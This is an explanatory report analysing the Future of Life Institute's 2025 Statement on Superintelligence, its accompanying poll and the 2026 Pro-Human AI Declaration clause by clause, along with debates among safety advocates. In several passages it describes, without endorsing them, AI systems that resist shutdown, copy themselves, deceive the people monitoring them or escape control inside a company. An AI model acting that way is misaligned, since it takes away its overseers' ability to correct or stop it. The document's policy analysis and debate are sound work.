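On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many of these people signed. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

The condition about scientific consensus deals directly with loss of control, while the condition about public buy-in is broader. Even if researchers agreed that they could keep a superintelligence under control, the public could still refuse it because it would end their jobs or offend their faith, and the prohibition would continue. A union member or a pastor who signs therefore keeps a say even after engineers have solved the control problem. This makes the Statement a good example of a bridging frame, although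 its demand is narrow.

The conditions are also only a minimum. Signatories ask that nobody lift the prohibition before both are met, but they do not promise to lift it afterwards, so people who want superintelligence banned forever can sign alongside people who hope to see it in ten years. Even the Statement's promoters described it in different ways. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

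The Statement doesn't specify how to decide when scientists agree, how much public support is enough, which countries' publics count, or who would enforce the prohibition. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the website now dates to March 2026, uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system could meet the press release's definition well before the preamble's. Under either definition, AI that only matched human experts would remain legal, although Aguirre had argued in March for stopping such systems if they could act on their own.

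The table applies the five reading questions to Hawley's speech, the evangelical letter and the Statement with its preamble.

| Question | Hawley's speech | Evangelical letter | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they name AI escaping control? | No | Yes | Yes, as a lack of safe and controllable development |
| Do they single out superintelligence or highly autonomous systems? | No, apart from one passing mention | Yes | Yes |
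| Do they ask for a measure that would reduce the danger? | Perhaps, through government inspection | Weakly, through an advisory council | Yes, a prohibition |
| Do they accept AI that people can control? | Partly, but not driverless trucks, however safe | Yes | Yes |
| Do they object to enhancement or automation as such? | Yes, to both | Not directly, though they fear a world without work | No |

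The Statement clearly refers to loss of control, and so does the letter if one counts advice to the president as a measure. Hawley's speech does not. The word "pro-human" appears in the press release, which said that AI tools could bring a "pro-human AI renaissance", but not in the Statement or its preamble.

### The poll released with it

The institute published a poll alongside the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and learned that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The results therefore show what people think after a short briefing, which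 may differ from what they thought before.

The headline figure in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is 64%, the share of respondents who said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 34% chose waiting and 30% chose never. (Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute, as the article discloses.) Almost half of that 64% would thus reject superhuman AI even if scientists declared it safe.

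Tegmark overstated the poll's findings when he said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. He had subtracted only the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But 16%, including that 5%, were content with either fast development or development through normal business processes, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous. The other widely reported figure, 73% in favour of slow and heavily regulated development, came from a question about advanced AI in general. On another question, 64% backed an immediate pause. Respondents could support several approaches, so the poll doesn't show which one they would choose.

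Respondents rated six risks of superhuman AI as reasons not to develop it. Human extinction and systems that become impossible to control each reached 66%, concentration of power 65%, and the transformation of society and values 61%. The scores are so close that respondents seem to have disliked every risk on the list about equally, so their answers about reasons are of limited help.

More surprisingly, 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. Hawley had denounced roughly these ambitions a month earlier as incompatible with Americanism. The first item combines curing disease with abolishing death, so the 58% figure probably overstates support for immortality. Even so, opposition to superintelligence in this sample did not come with general opposition to transhumanist aims.

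### What a signature shows

Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories when the statement launched. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, soon reported over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

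The famous signatories were unusually varied. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible; Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The religious signatories included Moore, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Harari, whose book Bannon had used to expose transhumanism, also signed.

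A signature shows that someone was willing to support the prohibition in public, but not why. Trump's allies probably took some risk by signing, because David Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI, had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" about AI's dangers only a week earlier.

Several signatories gave their reasons in the press release. Moore repeated, almost word for word, the evangelical letter's sentence about machines nobody knows how to control. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that we could "neither understand nor control". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, spoke of dignity and justice. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, "grooms" children and makes fortunes from advertising, and said this was what companies really meant by superintelligence. He was complaining about products that already exist, which the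 prohibition would leave on sale. The institute chose which quotations to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how common each reason was.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed the October statement. In June he had told Salon that talk of superintelligence helped AI companies raise money and attract attention, though he also thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than he once expected. He may have become more worried by October, or he may have thought a prohibition was sensible even if the companies were exaggerating.

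The Statement shows that people can agree on a remedy while blaming different things for the problem. The agreement could last as long as superintelligence remains uncontrollable and unpopular. If scientists announced they could control it, they would answer Russell's stated objection but not Bannon's complaint about godless men seeking eternal life.

The press release gives no reason for Bannon's signature. In May 2026 he also signed a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Either fear of losing control of AI or simple distrust of Silicon Valley might well lead someone to ask for that.

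## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, clause by clause

The October Statement asked people with different worries to support one demand. Within three months, the Future of Life Institute was trying to get many of them to agree on a programme and settle what the "pro-human" movement stood for. On 4 March 2026 it released the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has a short preamble and 33 principles.

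### A closed meeting in New Orleans

The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several workshops followed by a gathering in New Orleans to ratify the text. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 people came to a Marriott there without knowing who else would attend. The meeting ran from 26 to 28 January under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

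The participants who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them. Allen, who had left *War Room* for a campaign group called Humans First, had also attended a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not travel to New Orleans but helped with the drafting. She joined because, she argued, legislators can ignore a teachers' union that asks for child safety but get nervous when other unions, churches and some of their own allies ask for it too.

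The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", explaining that the companies' size and money had let their views dominate other conferences. The institute had involved industry leaders in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its 23 Asilomar principles for AI research. Aguirre told Nguyen that some of those former colleagues now ran companies racing each other to AGI, and that the US government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

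Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum wrote an account of the meeting called *Keep The Future Human*, the same title as Aguirre's essay. She reports that Aguirre opened with the argument of *Control Inversion*, that superintelligence absorbs power. He added that many weaker AGIs would not keep each other in check, because they could quickly improve themselves into stronger and less controllable ones. She then describes discussions of wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy, which match three of the declaration's five parts. She doesn't describe a discussion about control. The declaration's section on control may have come mainly from the institute, or her account may be incomplete.

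The least popular position had the approval of 94% of attendees, so only about five people can have withheld support. The organisers had chosen the guests, which makes the agreement less surprising than the mix of parties suggests. Allen recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not operate lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI should not have legal personhood. The last two points became clauses. On weapons, the final text bars AI only from controlling weapons of mass destruction, which would not restrict most autonomous weapons.

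### Who signed, and how firmly

By 5 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim and Bengio had also signed the October Statement. Other signatories included Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. The organisations included the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Toscano's Institute for Family Studies.

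The variety of the organisations is more informative than their number. A list from April included the Arizona Green Party, several very small businesses and a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, and it named some organisations twice. The list appeared on the same site as the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey that found wide support for the principles.

Signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, according to a sentence that precedes them in the Future of Life Institute's PDF of the declaration. So we can't infer from Bannon's signature that he supports a right to delete one's data from AI training sets, or from Nader's that he wants superintelligence prohibited. By December this sentence was missing from the main text on the declaration's website, so a visitor could easily assume that the signatories had all endorsed all 33 principles as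 written.

Some organisations stated reservations. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and public life, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest US federation of unions, backed "the spirit of the Principles" and the five headings, but added its own statement, which called work "an essential element of human dignity", rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and listed eight policies, starting with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. The statement does not mention superintelligence.

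The oddest signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, whose name was fourth on the website by December. The organisers kept his industry out of the drafting, and one clause repeats the October call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Suleyman leads a team trying to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". On Microsoft's website, he defines this as controllable AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it". The declaration's preamble likewise hopes for AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Suleyman may believe that his systems would fall outside the prohibition, or he may agree only with the spirit of the declaration.

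### The 33 principles

*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), by the news agency AFP, refers to 34 principles, one more than the final declaration has, probably because an earlier draft repeated one. That draft, on the Future of Life Institute's page for the New Orleans event, lists the clause on honesty about capabilities under both control and corporate accountability.

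The table lists every clause in the final text. The last column is a judgement about which clauses would help people keep control of AI systems, and a reader could reasonably include one or two more, such as No Regulatory Capture.

| Main concern and heading | Clauses | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: "Keeping Humans in Charge" | 7: Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control; No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight; Capability Honesty | Direct, except for Capability Honesty, which is indirect |
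| Concentration of power: "Avoiding Concentration of Power" | 6: No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; No Corporate Welfare; Genuine Value Creation; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; Avoid Societal Lock-In | Indirect for Avoid Societal Lock-In |
| Children and relationships: "Protecting the Human Experience" | 7: Defense of Family and Community Bonds; Child Protection; Right to Grow; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; No Behavioral Addiction | None |
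| Liberty and privacy: "Human Agency and Liberty" | 6: No AI Personhood; Trustworthiness; Liberty; Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy; Avoiding Enfeeblement | Indirect for No AI Personhood and Avoiding Enfeeblement |
| Liability: "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" | 7: No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability; Independent Safety Standards; No Regulatory Capture; Failure Transparency; AI Loyalty | Indirect for Developer Liability, Personal Liability and Independent Safety Standards |

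On this count, six clauses deal with loss of control directly, seven have some bearing on it, and 20 have none. One of the seven, Avoid Societal Lock-In, rules out AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". An unstoppable superintelligence would do that, but so could a government that used obedient AI to watch everyone. Avoiding Enfeeblement would work against passive loss of control through dependence on AI. The personhood clause is relevant because a system with legal rights might have a claim not to be switched off, although some safety advocates object to the clause for other reasons.

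The Personal Liability clause would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for systems "causing catastrophic harm", or for prohibited systems aimed at children. The threat might make executives more careful, but it would deter them less from risking the worst outcome, because there might be no courts left to prosecute them.

### The seven clauses on control

The clause "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" states the aim that humanity must remain in control and that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". No court could enforce this, because it gives nobody in particular a duty. It also does little to prevent gradual handovers. The chief executive in Aguirre's essay, who clicks "yes, go ahead" on whatever the AI recommends, has still chosen to delegate, as the clause allows.

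Under the Meaningful Human Control clause, people should have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. This is close to Aguirre's definition in *Control Inversion*, except that the declaration covers shutdown in a separate clause. The Meaningful Human Control clause applies to every AI system, however weak. Because nobody fully understands how today's large models produce their answers, a law with this wording could ban ordinary chatbots. Legislators would first have to decide how much understanding is enough.

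"No Superintelligence Race" keeps both conditions of the October Statement and, like the statement, doesn't say who decides when they are met. The declaration also doesn't define superintelligence, though the October preamble did. The clause's title is slightly misleading, since the clause would also stop a single developer with no competitors. A workable law would need something inspectors can measure, such as Aguirre's caps on computation, but the declaration contains no numbers.

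The Off-Switch clause is much closer to legal language. It requires powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. A legislature would have to define "powerful" and "promptly", which is ordinary drafting work. The practical difficulty is that once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can switch off every copy, because each operator controls only their own. Such a release would comply with the clause even if some operators were criminals who didn't intend to use the switch.

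No Reckless Architectures bars developers from designing AI systems "so that they can" copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The quoted phrase is ambiguous. If it refers to the developer's purpose, the clause does not cover the main worry, because the developer of a system that learned during training to resist shutdown could truthfully say that this was never part of the design.

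If the words refer to the result instead, the clause is very broad. An agent that can copy files and run programs may well be able to copy itself, and Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that models such as Claude could already write and improve their own code. The part about weapons of mass destruction is more straightforward. A government could enact it almost unchanged for its own arsenal by requiring a person to make every decision to launch.

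Independent Oversight may be the most useful clause to a regulator. It calls for highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" to be reviewed before development by independent people with the power to prohibit them. Testing a finished model before release could be too late if the model had already escaped control inside the company. A law would still have to create the reviewing body and decide who judges whether controllability is obvious, because developers could exempt themselves if they made that judgement.

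Capability Honesty requires "clear, accurate and honest representations" of what AI systems can and can't do. It could become law with few changes, since regulators already penalise companies that mislead customers. The clause would help with loss of control if a company had to disclose, for example, that its model could deceive the people monitoring it. It would also cover ordinary product claims, such as a firm exaggerating how well its app teaches algebra.

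The off-switch, honesty and weapons provisions are therefore the closest to law. The prohibition on superintelligence would probably reduce the danger more than any of them, but it is also among the clauses that need the most work.

### What a quick reader could miss

The preamble lists the risks of the "race to replace" as risks to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democratic government, and then to childhood, family, faith and community. It does not list extinction or the loss of human control over AI systems. It mentions control only when it describes a better future with "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". Readers who already know Aguirre's argument will notice the word "controllable", but others may take it to mean well made.

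Extinction is missing from the 33 principles as well. The nearest phrase is "catastrophic harm", in the clause on criminal penalties.

Pre-Deployment Safety Testing would require developers to test chatbots, "like drugs", for their effects on suicidal thoughts, mental illness and people in crisis, and for "other known harms". This heading is also easy to misread, because AI safety researchers usually use the phrase to mean checking whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade its overseers. A dangerous ability that no earlier model had would hardly count as a known harm. Nothing else in the declaration requires routine testing for such abilities, though Independent Safety Standards could lead to it.

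The declaration covers many topics but gives surprisingly little attention to misuse. It bars AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction, but no clause deals specifically with AI that helps people build them. It also leaves out most of Aguirre's mechanisms, including the limits on computing power, the controls on chips and the treaty with China. A trade unionist or a pastor might have found those hard to support or understand, so leaving them out presumably made agreement easier.

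Union members might be disappointed too. The preamble warns that AI will replace people "in most jobs", but no principle forbids employers from replacing people with it. Under the closest clauses, companies should share AI's benefits broadly, and decisions about its role in transforming work need democratic support. In its supplement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute goes further and calls for technology that "does not lead to the displacement of workers".

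### "Altering or replacing humanity itself"

The preamble states that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." Advocating replacement is successionism. Altering humanity could mean genetic engineering, brain implants or uploading minds to computers, and a person might want any of these without wanting humanity to end. The sentence attributes both enhancement and replacement to one group.

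The institute wrote the preamble itself, as the draft on its event page shows, which is a little surprising given Aguirre's earlier openness to human upgrades. None of the 33 principles restricts human enhancement, so religious signatories who oppose transhumanism got a sentence they could agree with but no policy. A transhumanist who feared superintelligence could accept every clause on control and object only to this line.

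The PDF also contains two unexplained links, one to a YouTube video and the other to a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They are presumably meant as evidence for the "influential fringe", since nothing else in the declaration refers to people's published views.

In *The Merge*, Altman argued that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. He thought humans and AI would then come into conflict, as two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, so a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". He used the term for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, he guessed, people would become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. Miller used the word "bootloader" at the National Conservatism conference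 to accuse AI developers of wanting this outcome, whereas Altman presented it as something to avoid.

The post is good evidence that an influential person has advocated altering humanity, but not that he wants to replace it, since he proposed the merger to prevent that. Like safety advocates, Altman fears that people would lose a contest with something more intelligent. His remedy is much less convincing, because a human joined to a superintelligence might have as little say as Aguirre's fern at General Motors. But he also ended with a call for worldwide coordination, and in a footnote he compared "attention hacking" to an epidemic of sugar. Both positions are probably in line with the declaration.

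*The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) dates the post to 2017. Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, contrasts it with Altman's statement of 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". By then Altman, the head of OpenAI, was using nearly the same words as the declaration. Torres doesn't believe him, and sees students' reliance on chatbots and teenagers' attachment to them as early stages of the merger.

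Torres also makes a distinction missing from the preamble, between devices such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve people's lives while leaving them human, and mind uploading, which would turn them into something else. Drawing a similar line would let the coalition reject Altman's more extreme hopes without appearing to reject medicine. But Torres later blurs the difference between altering people and replacing them, by claiming that Altman's "best-case scenario" ends with most people enslaved and eliminated. In the post, Altman wanted "one team" whose members would all care about everyone else.

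### Three accounts of the same text

Aguirre, Tegmark and Toscano all promoted the declaration in the week of its release, and none described it mainly as protection against AI that people can't control.

Aguirre called the movement "an immune response" to a race to replace humans. He said in the press release that AI companies had harmed children and were about to eliminate jobs and give extraordinary power to "a handful of billionaires and their machines". At the New Orleans meeting, he had argued instead that superintelligence would take power away from the people who built it. Both could happen in turn, with billionaires gaining power from controllable AI and then losing it to a more capable successor. But a journalist with only the press release would read only about the billionaires' gain.

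Tegmark did bring up superintelligence, but as a threat to employment. In AFP's story as printed by Dawn (2026), he said superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". That claim goes beyond the October definition, which covered only cognitive tasks. It also gives people a reason to oppose even a perfectly controllable superintelligence, and the clause's condition about public buy-in allows for such opposition.

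Toscano's comments moved furthest from the topic of loss of control. He said in the press release that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The preamble attributes such ambitions to a fringe, but he attributes them to an entire industry and the government. He may have been thinking of chatbots replacing parents and friends, which the declaration does address. But his statement is a badly incomplete description of the 33 principles, most of which concern ordinary matters such as monopolies, labels and legal liability.

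Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America spoke more directly about catastrophe than any of the three. He told Nguyen that Altman and Musk no longer reacted to the risk of "an existential threat to humanity". He also mentioned the psychological damage of life online and the unequal distribution of wealth. A left-wing organiser was raising the safety advocates' central fear, while the institute's own leaders talked to the press about jobs and billionaires.

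### What reached the public

The press release highlighted three of the principles: no AI personhood, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for some executives. None comes from the part on control, and the release's description of the declaration doesn't mention the proposed prohibition of superintelligence. AFP's story gave the same three examples. For systems not aimed at children, the declaration's test for jailing executives is "catastrophic harm". AFP changed this to "serious harm", which would include far more accidents.

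Nguyen's opening summary emphasised concentrated power, the wellbeing of children and families, and human liberty. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reposted only that opening, so readers who didn't follow the link saw even less about control.

Ekō, the campaign group that had collected signatures for the October Statement, presented the declaration to the public in several ways. In its main petition, it says AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out", and asks for laws against "runaway AI". The petition refers to survival more plainly than the declaration does, but most of the page is about billionaires, surveillance, addictive products and rising bills. Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) reduces the declaration to its five headings and aims for a million signatures. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) prints only the preamble and the seven clauses on control.

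| Version | Does it mention the ban on superintelligence? | What else it keeps about control |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, by Hardin | No | The heading "Keeping Humans in Charge" and a poll result about humanity staying in control |
| News story by AFP | No | A headline about human control, and the same heading |
| Report by Nguyen | No | A poll result about humans staying in charge, and Minsky's remark |
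| Excerpt from the Institute for Family Studies | No | Nothing specific |
| Petition by Ekō | No | The words "Keep Humans in Charge" |
| *Say No To Reckless AI* | Yes | All seven clauses |

The declaration refers to loss of control by the test this reference uses. It mentions AI that resists shutdown, singles out superintelligence and highly autonomous systems, proposes measures against them, and accepts AI that people can control. The test gives a mixed answer only on the question about enhancement and automation, which the preamble criticizes but the principles do not forbid.

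Most of the shorter versions keep only the phrase about humans being in charge. A nurse could reasonably take that to mean that a doctor should make the diagnosis, and a screenwriter that a studio should hire people. Neither reading involves a machine that resists being switched off. The press isn't solely to blame, since the institute chose the examples in its own release.

Even the petition page that prints the control clauses in full leaves an off-switch and a ban on superintelligence out of the statement visitors sign. That statement calls on governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships", hold AI companies accountable and invest in useful technology.

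## Objections from safety advocates to their allies' view of technology

The declaration's preamble accuses an "influential fringe" of wanting to alter humanity. That fringe includes some of the people who first warned about superintelligence, and they think many of their religious and populist allies are wrong about technology. Other safety advocates object that the allies' language will lead to laws that do little about loss of control. Either objection can be right without the other, because an ally could be wrong about brain implants and still vote for a good treaty, or be right about job losses and still divert a campaign from its purpose.

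### Transhumanists who want superintelligence stopped

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and in 2002 published a founding paper on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, joined the debate in about 1999 on a mailing list for transhumanists. *Transhumanism and AI*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates discuss strategy, explains that transhumanists worried about extinction so early because they already took powerful future technology seriously and all their hopes depended on humanity surviving to use it. The article adds that most AI safety experts today are probably not transhumanists.

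Yudkowsky (2007) defended transhumanism as ordinary humanism applied to unfamiliar cases. He argued that if life and health are good, they are still good for someone who could live for a million years, and moral philosophy needs no special exception for such cases. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* traced the movement to rational humanism, which bases morality on science and critical reason instead of revelation. The Vatican bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image. Transhumanists and the Vatican could both sincerely call themselves "pro-human" and still disagree about gene editing.

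A person can easily want both a much longer life and a stop to superintelligence, because someone who hopes to live for a thousand years has more to lose than someone who expects eighty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a different reason in *Are you anti-technology?* on the book's website. They say they are not, and that they support nuclear power, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and the enhancement of human intelligence. They care about who bears the risk. They think people may gamble with their own lives if they understand the danger, and they even applaud London's industrialisation, although its coal smoke gave bystanders lung cancer. They object to superintelligence because a company that builds it gambles with the whole species, at what they consider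 awful odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hope that enhancement could make AI safe. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website, that an AI system clever enough to work out how to align superintelligence would itself be dangerous, and that we could not check its answer. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell real knowledge from the feeling of having it. They think people a step or two cleverer than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and would have much the same emotions as the rest of us. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They admit that this may not work and that people could reasonably fear a power grab. The blogger tsvibt adds in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that smarter people could produce some of the abundance others hope to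 get from AGI, which would weaken the motive to build it.

The enhancement plan would take years or decades, and *Transhumanism and AI* predicts that AI will overtake us well before a genetically enhanced generation grows up. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't outpace AI, so they want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. This allows them to ally with people who reject enhancement. They offer to "shake hands" with anyone who does on a shutdown, and to argue later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised.

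Allen, who has spent years attacking transhumanism, has been similarly accommodating. He called the declaration the result of a "painstaking consensus" among people ranging from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites", according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that mainly covers video games. He added that even ideological opponents deserve a say over such technology.

Torres rejects this kind of truce. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, October 2025), Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind AI safety. The charge of hiding is weak, since they openly propose a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" on their website and invite researchers and funders to get in touch. But an evangelical ally who read that phrase might well decide that the fringe mentioned in the preamble was part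 of the movement against superintelligence.

### Bostrom's argument against a long delay

Bostrom now disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about stopping the development of superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

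His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average remaining life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

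where *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The figure of 1,400 years does much of the work, because if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

In another of his models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Eventually, another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die during that year. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that would take a little over nine years.

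A launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone looks acceptable in Bostrom's analysis mainly because he considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who also counts the interests of future generations would probably want to wait much longer.

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach AGI quickly, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when they can test the actual system. He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position "AI accelerationism" and finds it "abhorrent". Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him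 before he reaches 65.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could harden into a permanent ban. He thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a political mobilisation that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The pro-human coalition hopes to bring about something like that mobilisation. The Future of Life Institute replies indirectly in the declaration, saying that controllable AI tools can help create "unprecedented health and prosperity". If such tools could slow ageing, Bostrom would have much less reason to hurry, and he concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a longer wait. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much medicine can achieve without it, which nobody knows.

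### What "until" leaves undecided

The declaration repeats the October ban on superintelligence "until" there is scientific consensus and public support. Governments could lift the ban once those conditions are met, but they wouldn't have to. This suits Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the alignment problem is solvable and want people to build superintelligence eventually, as well as a pastor who thinks AI should always remain a tool.

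The two sides would disagree again about how to reach the scientific consensus. People who want superintelligence one day have a much stronger reason to fund research on controlling it than people who never want it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that unenhanced researchers are nowhere near a solution and may not recognise one. If they are right, allies who persuaded governments to ban human enhancement could make the "temporary" prohibition permanent, even if its wording stayed the same.

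Legislators would also have to decide whether a ban expires unless they renew it, which favours people who want superintelligence eventually, or lasts until they repeal it, which favours people who don't. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration despite their long-term hopes. On this point they are closer to their religious allies than to him.

Some safety advocates use "until" to make a much smaller demand. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. He argues that if China could steal the technology, American laboratories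 would be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Better security would meet his condition for resuming, even without scientific consensus or public consent. A signatory who heard Christiano call for a pause "until" a condition was met could easily overestimate how much the two agreed.

### Legal personhood for AI

AI personhood means that the law treats AI systems as holders of rights or duties. The declaration's clause on personhood says that governments must not grant it to AI systems and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The forum post *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* takes the second part to mean that nobody should build sentient AI. It suggests that the clause is probably meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming an AI system.

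The ban on AI personhood also has a safety rationale. An AI system that could own property, sign contracts and go to court could gather resources lawfully, and it might also have a claim not to be switched off. The ban would do little against a system that ignored the law or persuaded people to run companies on its behalf, but it would at least prevent courts from siding with the system against people trying to shut it down.

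Someone concerned with AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed or wronged, could readily support the part about design, since a system that can suffer can't be mistreated if nobody builds it. But a developer might build one anyway, perhaps by accident, because there is no agreed test for sentience. The ban on legal personhood has no exception for this case, so it would deny standing to a being that deserved it by the clause's own reasoning.

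Researchers who study AI's moral and legal status disagree with much of the coalition's position. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, another forum post, reports that at the Davos meeting of political and business leaders, Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood. It also reports that Joshua Gellers, a political scientist who has written about rights for robots, objected to the wider public discussion. The quick agreement on personhood in New Orleans suggests that few people there shared Gellers's concerns.

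The coalition has a fairly good answer. Governments protect animals from cruelty without letting them own property or sign contracts, and could do the same for AI systems. The declaration does not rule this out. A sentient system that did not want to be switched off would be a harder case, because its welfare would conflict directly with human control over it.

### Would protecting jobs or stopping data centres help?

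Many of the coalition's members want measures against job losses or new data centres. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably slow AI a little, even though their supporters have other aims. Extra time reduces the risk of losing control only if people use it well, for example by improving methods of control faster than developers improve capabilities. The table uses rough judgements to compare some of these measures with a cap on computing power like Aguirre's.

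| Measure | How it could reduce loss of control | Main limitation | Cost to useful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on new US data centres | Leaves less computing power for the largest training runs | Companies can build abroad, or move existing chips from serving customers to training | High, because all users compete for scarce computing |
| Tax on data centres | Makes large training runs more expensive | The richest developers can afford it | Moderate |
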